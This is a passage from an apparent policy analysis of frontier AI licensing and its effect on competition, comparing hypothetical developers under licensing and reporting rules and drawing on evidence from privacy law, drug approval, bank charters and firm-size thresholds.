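The Board needs people who understand frontier training, and many of them have worked for the leading companies. According to *Certified Safe*, about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with 9 percent of all doctorate holders. In 2024 the Commerce Department chose Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI before founding a nonprofit, as head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. Such hiring is hard to avoid and need not lead to favoritism. But an official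 who came from A would find A's methods more familiar than B's, and one who hoped to return to A would have a reason not to offend it.

The developer then applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the training schedule, its safety measures and the security of its data centers, and predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training. A can base its predictions on its own earlier runs. B has to rely more on published scaling laws, so its predictions will probably be less accurate. If the model turns out much more capable than predicted, the Board can pause the run. A developer that rents its chips has to keep paying for them during a pause, at about $1.4 million a day for a 100-day run at the threshold.

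The safety measures must include a "safety buffer" that protects against abilities somewhat beyond those the developer expects. Anthropic and OpenAI would find this part of the form easy because the idea comes from policies they wrote for themselves. The security requirement could be more even-handed, because the office can certify a data center in advance and B could rent space in a certified one. But C would need approval for every site in its network.

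While the model trains, the office and the developer agree on a list of requirements and a plan of experiments to show that the model meets them. The office leads on the requirements, and the developer leads on the experiments. In aviation, much of the list comes from a standing code, and the FAA adds "special conditions" for novel designs. It added 32 for the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft. The FAA also publishes guidance on how to satisfy common requirements, and *Certified Safe* recommends the same for AI.

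The first applicants would strongly influence that guidance, because the office would learn from their experiments. The proposal suggests that the office could save staff time by obtaining automated tests from "more trusted developers". B might then have to pass tests that A had designed around its own models. C, with its unusual training method, could face a long list of special conditions and no guidance on how to meet them.

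After training, the developer runs the experiments and argues that the results satisfy each requirement. The office gets full access to the model, repeats a sample of the tests and can ask for more. Outside experts may help. Those who have tested A's earlier models already know its systems and staff, while B's experts would have to learn these from scratch. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can retrain it and repeat many of the tests, or accept limits on who may use it. A can sell to a short list of vetted customers. C publishes its weights, so it would have to retrain the model or give up.

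An approved developer gets a list of permitted uses, and any other use is illegal. The office keeps inspecting the developer and collecting incident reports, which it can use to judge later applications. By its third model, A has a file of tests and inspections that B cannot buy. The file can also hurt A, since it will contain any failures. Established companies also update their models often, and Guha and colleagues ask when an update is large enough to need a new license. If most updates needed one, A would apply far more often than C.

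### Why an honest office may take longer over a newcomer

Officials who approve a harmful model can expect hearings and headlines. If they delay a harmless one, few people outside the company will notice. Suppose that they treat a wrong approval as K times as bad as a wrong refusal. They will approve a model only if they think the probability p that it is dangerous is low enough:

p < 1 / (1 + K)

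If K is 199, the limit is 0.5 percent. Suppose also that each clean round of tests takes three weeks and halves the officials' estimate. An applicant whose model they first put at p₀ then needs

log₂(p₀ / 0.005)

rounds. The starting estimates below are invented. They differ because the officials know A's engineers and earlier models, and the three models could be equally safe.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
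|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' first estimate of danger | 2% | 8% | 16% |
| Clean rounds needed | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Wait | 42 days | 84 days | 105 days |
| Share of a 90-day selling period lost relative to A | None | 47% | 70% |

B's extra six weeks of waiting would require about $69 million in cash, three times the high estimate of its fixed compliance costs. The gap between A and B depends only on the ratio of the first two estimates, as long as A needs some testing. A more lenient limit would shorten both waits but leave B six weeks behind. Testing during training would help more, and *Certified Safe* recommends that developers submit results as soon as they have them.

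The proposal accepts that firms with more products are likely to get faster approvals and need less evidence, even without lobbying. But it calls the burden on entrants a "shallow" problem that subsidies and extra help from the office can solve. A subsidy could easily cover B's paperwork, but $69 million is a lot for a program meant for small firms. Extra help is more promising, because officials who get to know B before it files will start from a better-informed estimate.

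B could also sue. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* counts administrative law among the main legal constraints on model licensing, and American courts can overturn an agency decision that the agency can't justify. But a lawsuit would probably take longer than the 90 days in which B's model was worth selling.

### When the rule requires only reporting

Under a law like California's SB 53, B publishes its report and releases its model on the same day. If officials distrust B, they can read its report more closely or open an investigation, but B has customers in the meantime, so a bad first impression hurts B far less than it would under a licensing system.

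Slow or timid officials also have a different effect under licensing than under reporting rules. Guha and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which almost 55 percent of the sample had violated federal reporting requirements, and officials had avoided punishing the violators. Weakly enforced reporting rules may do little for safety, but they don't keep anyone out, whereas an equally slow licensing office would hold up every applicant.

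Reporting rules still leave some room for favoritism. The European Commission, for example, can exempt a model or add one. Reporting can also be easier for large organizations. When a 2020 executive order told federal agencies to list their uses of AI, large agencies managed it more easily than small ones because they had more resources, not because of an official's opinion of them.

Registration might even reduce the newcomer's disadvantage, because officials would at least know of B if the government later introduced a license. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) treats registration of frontier models as infrastructure that governments need to write and apply later rules.

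### Is a small group easier to watch?

Guha and colleagues consider licensing especially prone to capture. They cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state requires licenses for health care jobs. They worry more about AI licensing because it could put the frontier out of reach for almost everyone.

A crash test can imitate the accidents that cars have, but a general-purpose AI model has no single use for a test to imitate. A licensing office would therefore have to decide which dangers matter and how much evidence is enough, and the people best able to advise it work for the applicants. Stanford HAI's brief warns of a "dangerous dynamic" between industry experts and the legislators who depend on them. It favors incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight, which would let officials check companies' claims without a large new staff.

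*Certified Safe* responds that a high threshold leaves few companies to regulate, so the office could study each project closely with far fewer staff than the FAA's certification service, which has more than 1,400. Journalists, legislators and rival companies could also follow five applicants more easily than five hundred, and would notice if one of them always got its license first.

Five companies can also agree on a position more easily than hundreds of customers and future entrants can. The office might depend on those companies for money as well. Fees from regulated companies supply slightly more than half of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's budget for medical product safety, and *Certified Safe* suggests similar fees for AI while warning of the risk of capture. If five companies paid equal fees, each would provide a fifth of the fee income.

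Timing also weakens the reply. The office would be easiest to watch in its first years, when only the leading developers applied, but it would write its tests and guidance in those same years. If the threshold stayed fixed, dozens of developers might later cross it and face standards built around the leaders' methods.

Discretion can hurt incumbents as well as allow capture. The Trump administration's informal restrictions in the summer of 2026 fell on Anthropic and OpenAI. An office with broad discretion might punish a leading company that had annoyed the president as readily as it favored one that had pleased him. Entrants would gain little from that, since investors dislike unpredictable approval no matter which companies it hurts first.

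### What the companies asked for

If incumbents expect licensing to protect them, we would expect them to lobby for it, and two did in 2023. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, proposed licenses to the Senate in May, and Microsoft published a plan the same month to require them for both powerful models and the data centers that run them. But in May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

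The table covers the main disputes since then. Every measure after the first row is lighter than a license.

| Measure | Supported | Opposed or wanted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for powerful models, 2023 | OpenAI, Microsoft | Andreessen Horowitz |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz |
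| New York's RAISE Act, as signed in 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic, unless a national standard replaced them |

Anthropic is the only one of the six that supported all three state measures, though its co-founder Jack Clark objected that large fines for technical violations in an earlier, stricter version of the RAISE Act could endanger smaller companies. The Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, two trade groups that include Google, lobbied against SB 53, so Google did not need to campaign against it under its own name. Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Governor Newsom signed it.

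OpenAI's request on SB 53 is the closest example in this record of an applicant gaining an advantage from earlier approvals. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such federal agreements. The arrangement would have spared both companies duplicate work, which is a reasonable goal, but it would also have let a developer use its relationship with one regulator to satisfy another, and a newcomer would have had no such relationship to use.

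The companies disagreed most sharply about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In June 2025 lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon pressed the Senate to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei publicly argued that the ban was too blunt and that Congress should require transparency instead. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

In 2026 the companies remained divided over federal rules. Anthropic wanted mandatory safety tests and was the only one of the six not to sign the July open letter on open weights. The letter did not mention licensing, so it is weak evidence of its signatories' views on the FRONTIER Act or the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill.

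### The money

Much of the companies' political money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had together given more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. The report treats this as one industry buying influence, but the total includes money from opposing sides.

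Leading the Future, the larger of two rival political networks, began in August 2025 with $100 million from backers such as Andreessen Horowitz. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports that it aimed to defeat candidates who favored stricter regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its goal as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers behind them. The other network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Meta set up its own super PACs for state races.

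*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 congressional primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42 percent, supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York legislature. Bores lost in June. OpenAI had welcomed the signed law, but its president was a main funder of the network that opposed Bores.

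The spending then slowed. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network had put $7.4 million into general-election races by October 26 and had $34 million left. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and observers attributed the caution to public anger over data centers and jobs. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million.

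The spending of even five companies may be hard to follow. Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### What the record can prove

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incumbents, but they disagreed about SB 1047 and federal preemption. This evidence doesn't fit the simplest account of regulatory capture, in which the leading companies unite behind regulation to shut out competitors. If Campaign Legal Center's total includes Leading the Future's first $100 million, more than half of that total went to a network that opposes stricter rules. A company that was counting on a license to protect it would not normally pay to defeat the politicians most likely to require one.

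The record also doesn't rule out that incumbents would seek licensing rules that favor them. Most of these disputes concerned reporting duties and liability, which give an office little power to keep a rival out. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is therefore weak evidence of whether it would welcome a license written on its own terms. Incumbents can also benefit from blocking regulation if that leaves them free to use their lead. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is equally ambiguous, because the company already had the kind of safety framework that the law requires.

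Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups and advocates for them in Washington, but it also holds shares in OpenAI, so it is harder to place on either side. Its opposition to licensing is decent evidence that investors in challengers expect licensing to hurt them, though the firm would benefit from light regulation whichever of its companies won.

The disagreement among incumbents could make an office somewhat harder to capture, because Anthropic and OpenAI would each have a reason to expose any favors the office did for the other. They would have much less reason to object to a test that both already run. B could afford to send someone to argue about the details of such a test, but C probably could not, since its three-year revenue is less than a quarter of what the two networks spent on Bores's race.

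## Evidence from regulation in other industries

There is no record of AI licensing to study, so the closest evidence comes from other fields. Economists have measured how privacy law, drug review, banking rules, labor law and stock-market disclosure rules affect large and small companies. These fields differ from frontier AI in many ways, so whether a result applies to AI licensing depends mostly on what caused it.

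### Privacy rules with no size exemption

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect on May 25, 2018. It covers almost any organization, large or small, that handles EU residents' personal data, and fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue. The EU AI Act similarly gives all developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP the same duties, whatever their revenue.

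Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. Throughout 2018 they loaded more than 27,000 popular sites through a connection that appeared to be in France and recorded which vendors each site contacted. A week after the GDPR took effect, the average site used about 15 percent fewer vendors, and three quarters of that drop came within two days of the deadline.

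The sites mostly kept the biggest vendors. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the whole market rose from 146 to 171, and Google and Facebook accounted for the entire increase. Of the sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9 percent kept Google's.

Google didn't need lower compliance costs than its rivals to gain from this. Website owners chose which vendors to keep, and Johnson and colleagues suggest they may have seen large vendors as legally safer or better. A business that buys AI could drop developer B for developer A for the same reasons, even if B had met every requirement that A had.

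By the end of 2018, vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels, though advertising, the category that regulators criticized most, was still 6 percent more concentrated. The later figures are less reliable, because the market was growing anyway and there was no clean control group. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to small vendors because they saw little risk of being fined, and the effect might have lasted longer if the law had been enforced.

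*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. Even websites with audiences outside the EU cut their connections to vendors, though the law didn't bind them. European AI rules could likewise affect which developers American customers choose.

Research on mobile apps found much larger effects. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available fell by almost a million, or about 32 percent, between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47 percent. In the researchers' survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven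 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. If developers could have told in advance which apps would succeed, they would have cancelled only the weak ones, and popular new apps would have kept appearing at nearly the old rate. When success is that hard to predict, a rule that discourages half of all entrants also eliminates about half of the future successes. Success in frontier AI is probably more predictable, since a developer without money for chips will almost certainly fail. But few people in 2023 could have known which of the funded challengers would be leaders three years later.

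The size of these effects is disputed. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) objects that the app study has no control group and omits a key variable, and so probably overestimates how many apps left because of the law. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to find unaffected apps to use as a control group, because the law applies to any developer with EU users. They show that the number of new apps on Apple's store also fell by about half, so a change specific to Google's store is unlikely to explain the drop in entry. They make no such comparison for the apps that left.

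Apps are also a poor match for today's frontier models. An app may earn so little that its developer would withdraw it rather than pay a lawyer, whereas even the high estimate of fixed compliance costs is only about 1 percent of B's budget. The app study is more relevant to the 2030s, when a small company might cross a fixed threshold with a $10 million training run.

### Faster approval for familiar companies

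Drug review resembles AI licensing more closely than privacy law does, because a company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (2004), Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues analyzed 766 drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000. After 15 months of review, the FDA had approved more than 40 percent of the drugs from the largest companies but only 15 percent of those from small ones.

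Officials' familiarity with the applicant accounted for an estimated 30 to 55 percent of large companies' advantage. A company with about six more previous applications than another could expect approval three months sooner, and a company with 30 applications could expect it 15 to 18 months sooner than one with a single application.

Carpenter and colleagues also looked for signs of political influence, using companies' lobbying spending, their age and whether they were American, and found no consistent support for it. Their explanation matches the earlier worked example, in which honest officials take longer to review a newcomer. The FDA can't undo the damage to its reputation from approving a dangerous drug, so it waits until it knows enough, and it already knows more about companies that apply often. Carpenter and colleagues argue that a familiar company can have an advantage even if its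 safety record is slightly below average.

The study probably understates the advantage because it includes only drugs that reached the FDA's final review. Small companies may have given up earlier, during the clinical trials, which the agency also supervises. But it is a working paper, and the companies it compares differ in many ways, so part of the apparent effect of familiarity may come from experienced staff writing better applications.

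Early entrants also tend to get faster reviews. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,080 FDA-approved drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006. The later a drug entered the market for its disease, the longer its review took. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of entry order added 3.6 months. Characteristics of the disease explained the pattern better than characteristics of the company, which suggests that patients press harder for a first treatment than for a fifth. An AI office might face similar pressure to approve the first model with a valuable new ability, and less pressure to approve a competitor's equivalent a few months later.

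Medical devices show the opposite pattern. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* describes the economist Ariel Dora Stern's finding that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device waits longer than the companies that follow. By a rough estimate, the delay costs it more than 7 percent of the product's expected lifetime revenue. Companies short of money were 25 to 52 percent less common among pioneers than among followers. Stern attributes the longer wait to uncertainty about what the regulator will require, not to the novelty of the technology.

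If AI licensing worked this way, the leaders would bear the cost of working out the first tests, and B could apply later under settled rules. How much B benefited would depend on how closely its model resembled theirs. C would be the first applicant with its training method and its way of releasing models, and it has the least money to spend on going first.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) comes closest to measuring what happens when a government eases an approval requirement. It compares types of medical device that the FDA deregulated with types that it did not. After deregulation, companies produced more and better technologies in the affected types, with the greatest increase among small and inexperienced firms. More firms entered, and procedures using the devices became cheaper. This supports the view that a license holds back challengers more than lighter requirements do,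 though there are far more device makers than frontier AI developers.

A three-month delay is a small part of the years a drug spends on the market, but it is about as long as most leading AI models stay ahead. However, the comparison with drugs may exaggerate the danger of entrenchment, because drug reviews often take more than a year, while the AI proposals with fixed waits specify about 45 days.

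### Why new banks stopped opening

Starting a bank in the United States requires a license, called a charter. An average of more than 130 new banks opened each year from 1976 to 2009, but only four opened from 2010 to 2015. Many people blamed the drop on the stricter regulation that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, estimated how the number of new banks in each US county from 1976 to 2013 depended on interest rates, population, income and the rules in force. Their model predicted 136 new banks for 2006, close to the actual 145. They then changed one set of conditions at a time in the model.

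| Conditions | New banks predicted per year | Fall from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy and rules of 2006 | 136 | None |
| Economy of 2013, without the changes that began in 2010 | 34 | 75% |
| Economy of 2006, with the changes that began in 2010 | 9 | 94% |

The weak economy and low interest rates alone would therefore have caused about three quarters of the decline. People sometimes take this to mean that regulation caused only the remaining quarter, but the effects overlap. A would-be banker may have several sufficient reasons not to open a bank. If each set of changes removes the same share of entrants whether or not the other is present, the number left is

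136 × (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.94) ≈ 2 banks a year

The 94 percent covers everything that changed around 2010, including a gloomier view of risk, so it doesn't isolate regulation's effect either. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could account for anywhere from 0 to 93 percent of the decline. They also note that existing banks cut back their expansion into new areas at the same time. Rules that applied only to newcomers, such as a 2009 increase from three to seven years in the time a new bank had to follow its approved business plan, therefore can't fully explain the decline.

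Later events cast some doubt on the economic explanation. Interest rates rose above 5 percent in 2023, about where they had been in 2006. Yet CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Improve the Bank Charter Application Process* (2025) still described new bank formation as being at an all-time low. It argued that regulators had been reluctant to charter financial technology companies and that a complex process involving several agencies deterred applicants. C might meet the same reluctance, because its organization and methods would be unfamiliar to the officials deciding its case.

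Cost and licensing could both limit competition in AI as well. Suppose that 100 companies consider training a frontier model and the cost of chips stops 95 of them. A license that deterred half of the remaining five would eliminate only two or three companies, so most of the industry's concentration would still be due to cost. But the license would have eliminated about half of the possible challengers. Supporters of licensing who say that cost causes the concentration and critics who say that a license would damage competition could both be right.

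Banks face less foreign competition than AI developers do. They compete mostly for local customers, so a bank that faced fewer new competitors in its county was fairly secure. An American licensing requirement would not keep users from downloading a Chinese open-weight model unless the government restricted those models too. Foreign competition would therefore limit what an incumbent AI developer gained from the absence of a domestic competitor, though it would not bring that competitor back.

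### Companies that stay just below a threshold

Many French labor laws apply only to firms with at least 50 workers, which must set up a works council, form a health and safety committee and report detailed information about their employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012) found an unusually large number of French firms with just under 50 workers in data from 1995 to 2007. The United States had no comparable set of duties at that size and no such bulge.

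The size of the bulge gives an estimate of what the rules cost, because some firm must be indifferent between stopping at 49 workers and growing past the threshold. For that firm,

α f(49) − 49w = α f(n) − τwn − F

Here α is the manager's ability, f(n) is what n workers produce, w is the wage, τ is the factor by which the rules raise the cost of each worker, and F is any fixed cost. The left side is the profit from staying small and the right side is the profit from growing. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules have the same effect on costs as a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

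Small firms gained from the threshold, while workers lost and large firms lost somewhat less than workers did. Small firms gained because regulated firms hired fewer people, which lowered wages, but a compute threshold is unlikely to make researchers or chips noticeably cheaper. AI developers could still cluster just below a compute threshold, which would mean that some productive challengers had stopped growing.

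American securities rules produced similar behavior. Companies have lighter disclosure and auditing duties if their publicly traded shares are worth less than certain amounts. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, studied annual reports from 1994 to 2018 and found that companies clustered below thresholds of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, but only in years when those thresholds were in force. Companies stayed below mainly by replacing shares with debt, without changing their operations. An AI developer could similarly reduce the compute that counts toward a threshold without giving up its product, for example by moving computation from training to inference.

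Ewens and colleagues estimate that complying with securities rules costs the median public company 4.1 percent of its market value over time, and that the burden is heavier for smaller companies because many of the costs are fixed. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation*, by contrast, finds only modest evidence of companies clustering below the $75 million threshold, mostly from 2003 to 2009 and almost none from 2010 to 2015. This pattern is partly consistent with Ewens and colleagues' finding that total costs rose for a few years after a 2002 law tightened the rules and have declined since.

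The decline in the number of public companies also has overlapping causes. Ewens and colleagues studied 21,066 private firms with venture capital and estimated that removing all regulatory costs would have raised the yearly chance of a stock market listing after 2000 from 0.95 to 1.4 percent. That explains only 7.4 percent of the fall in listings since before 2000, but it implies that the rules prevented about a third of the listings that would otherwise have taken place. The rules had little effect on whether public companies delisted, probably because those companies had already paid much of the cost.

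An AI developer's incentive to stay below a threshold depends on how far above it the developer planned to train. If better algorithms make the same compute g times as effective each year, then cutting a planned run of P FLOP to a threshold of T FLOP sets the developer back by

log(P / T) / log(g) years

Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At that rate, cutting a planned run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to just under 10^26 would set a developer back three weeks to two months, which is roughly the 45-day wait it might avoid. A developer planning 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be set back one to almost three years. Licensing would thus give developers slightly above the threshold a reason to stay below it, while the leaders would have no reason to cut back that far.

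Researchers studying French firms could count those with 49 and 50 workers, but outside estimates of training compute are too rough to show whether AI developers are stopping just below the American or the European threshold.

Developers can also avoid European rules by keeping a model out of Europe. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of EU visitors cut more vendors than those with a large share, perhaps because GDPR fines depend on worldwide revenue. AI Act fines depend on worldwide revenue too, so a developer that earned 2 percent of its revenue in Europe could be fined 3 percent of its total revenue, more than it earned there in a year.

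In the best-known case so far, Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU, but its complaint was about data-protection rules. That same month it published the weights of Llama 3.1-405B without excluding the EU, even though training that model took more than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act's duties for such models had not yet begun to apply, so this decision is weak evidence of how developers behave now.

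### What the studies predict for developers A, B and C

The drug results allow a rough estimate of how a license would affect the three developers. Suppose A has six more earlier applications than B. If A's advantage were as many days as in drug review, B would wait about 90 days longer than A. But drug reviews commonly last 15 months or more, so 90 days is at most a fifth of the total, and a fifth of a 45-day AI review would be nine days. The six-week gap in the earlier invented example lies between these figures.

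| Effect measured elsewhere | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide faster on familiar applicants | Gains | Waits 9 to 90 days longer than A | Waits at least as long as B, and probably longer because its methods are unusual |
| Cautious customers keep the largest supplier | Gains for some months | Might lose a quarter of its sales for six months, or $8 million | Loses little, because it has few sales |
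| Developers slightly above a threshold cut back | Trains too far above it | Cuts back if it planned only slightly more than 10^26 FLOP | Same as B |
| Fixed costs discourage entry more than they cause exit | Stays | Stays | Probably stays, unless costs are near the high estimate |

The lost sales would be about 0.4 percent of B's three-year AI spending, so B could survive them. The wait is a greater danger. If rivals surpass a model 90 days after it is ready, B would lose a tenth of its selling time by waiting nine days longer than A, and all of it by waiting 90 days longer.

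B might not close the gap by gaining experience. In the drug study, approval times fell fairly steadily as a company submitted more applications. If AI officials responded the same way, both A and B would get faster decisions with each model. B would catch up only if it applied more often than A or if familiarity mattered less after the first few applications. With only five or ten developers to watch, officials might get to know B quickly, an advantage few small drug companies have had.

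If the law required only reports, there would be no wait, and the securities studies would be the best guide. A, B and C would probably all stay, though some customers might move to A for a while, as websites moved to Google.

A license would probably not drive any of the three out in its first years either, because they already train above 10^26 FLOP and have paid many of the costs of doing so. It would more likely deter a fourth developer from starting because of the cost and the wait. If new AI developers responded as private companies did to the costs of a stock market listing, about one in three of those otherwise ready to enter would stay out. Researchers who counted only existing developers would miss them, so they would have to look for funded projects that stopped short of the threshold or never began.

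## Rule designs that spare smaller developers

A license would mostly deter developers that haven't started yet, so any relief for smaller developers has to be clear enough for them to rely on when they raise money. Lawmakers can exempt smaller developers, give them lighter duties or more time, or pay part of their costs. Each option leaves some models with less oversight.

### A revenue or spending test beside compute

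The simplest remedy is to add a money threshold that a developer must also pass before heavy duties apply. California, New York and Illinois use revenue. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses spending and would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A money threshold would continue to spare smaller developers as compute gets cheaper. Under this plan, a company that reached 10^26 FLOP in 2032 while spending only $10 million on training that year would still be exempt.

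A developer's revenue shows whether it can afford to comply, but its spending is a better measure of risk, because a well-funded lab can build a dangerous model before it sells anything.

Suppose a legislature is choosing among three triggers for a single license, which has the fixed costs estimated earlier ($2.6 million to $22 million over 36 months) and requires a 45-day wait before release. The revenue figure comes from the state laws, and the spending figure comes from the FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the U.S. House.

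| | Compute only | Compute and revenue | Compute and spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Above 10^26 FLOP | Also above $500 million revenue in the previous year | Also at least $1 billion AI spending over 36 months |
| Developer B | Covered | Exempt, at $67 million a year | Covered, at $2 billion |
| Developer C | Covered | Exempt, at under $2 million a year | Exempt, at $300 million |
| B's burden | Up to $22 million, plus $74 million to get through the wait | None | Same as compute only |
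| C's burden | Up to $22 million, plus $12 million to get through the wait | None | None |
| Models outside the license | All below 10^26 FLOP | Those, plus B's and C's | Those, plus C's |

The compute-only license could cost C 11 percent of its budget and B about 5 percent. The revenue version exempts both and makes only A wait, so B and C would gain up to 45 days on A with each release. The spending version exempts C but still covers B, which can probably afford the cost.

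Both exemptions cover a small share of the three developers' AI spending, since A accounts for 96 percent of it and A and B together for 99.5 percent. But C's model could be about as dangerous as B's, and nobody can withdraw it once C has published the weights. The spending version exempts the one release that can't be reversed. That may be acceptable to a legislature worried mainly about accidents inside the biggest labs, but much less so to one worried about misuse of published models.

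The dollar figure matters as much as the choice between revenue and spending. The revenue version would cover B if it used the FRONTIER Act's figure of $50 million over 36 months. ARI's test would cover B if at least 15 percent of B's yearly spending went to training. C would be right at the threshold, because its total AI spending averages exactly $100 million a year. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether computing time donated by C's members counts as spending.

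### Regulating the company

A law could also drop the compute test. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying the rules based on company size instead. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. B spends an average of $667 million a year and would be exempt, except perhaps in a year with an unusually large training run.

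Supporters of company-based triggers argue that training compute is getting harder to define. Lawmakers have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, to restart failed runs, or to keep training a model while people use it. States could decide differently, and developers could choose whichever method kept them below the threshold. Frontier companies change more slowly than their models do, so a company-based trigger needs fewer updates.

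A trigger based on the company, rather than on a model's training compute, would spare most startups and cover more of what incumbents do. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models in coding and mathematics in 2024 but almost certainly used too little compute to meet SB 1047's threshold. A company trigger would cover such a model because of the company that made it. It would also cover risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as the theft of a secret training method.

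The duties could also apply to the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest disclosures at regular intervals and before major decisions, so that nobody has to determine what counts as a new model. If a legislature licensed companies in the same way, B would need one approval instead of one per release. B would avoid repeated waits, but a refusal would shut it out entirely, and the shortage of new bank charters suggests that licensing companies can block new entrants.

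A developer might try to escape a spending-based rule by splitting its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be easy to notice in an industry with so few firms. The FRONTIER Act similarly counts a developer together with its affiliates.

They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. They think the largest companies would still need special rules in that case, and they favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They admit that they don't have "any very good answer" for regulating everyone else.

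### Tiers and the cost of growing

The FRONTIER Act's tiers are cumulative, so a large developer must meet all the requirements for a small one and more. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, told Ripon Advance that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". C's duties would cost it at most about $2.4 million over 36 months, or less than 1 percent of its budget, based on the high estimate for reporting and legal hours.

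The drawback is that C's safety work would get little scrutiny. The only risk assessments a developer has to include in its public report on each new model are those made under its safety framework, and C doesn't have to write a framework. Its report could legally contain little more than a contact address, a release date, the model's languages and its intended uses.

Critics of size exemptions object that they tax growth. A developer just below the limit knows that a few more sales will bring a full set of duties, and French companies facing a similar limit bunched at just under 50 workers. Whether AI developers would do the same depends on the cost of the duties and the speed of growth. Crossing a revenue limit of S pays off if the developer's sales would reach

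R > S + F / m

where F is the yearly cost of the duties and m is the profit on each extra dollar of sales. Take a limit of $500 million, the high estimate of fixed costs ($7.3 million a year) and a profit of 20 cents on the dollar. Only a developer whose sales would otherwise end up between $500 million and $537 million has a reason to hold back. If its sales double every year, it passes through that range in five weeks.

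A license that also delays releases is a stronger deterrent. If the delays cost 10 percent of sales, the range extends to about $596 million. A developer whose sales double every year still passes through that range in three months, but one growing 10 percent a year needs almost two years. The objection is therefore weak when applied to reporting duties or fast-growing companies, and stronger when applied to slow licensing.

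Spending limits are riskier than revenue limits in this respect, because a developer can stay below a spending limit only by buying less compute or hiring fewer people, and either choice weakens its next model. The FRONTIER Act counts spending over the last 36 months and updates the total monthly, so a developer can tell when it is nearing the limit, but spending from one expensive year stays in the total for three years.

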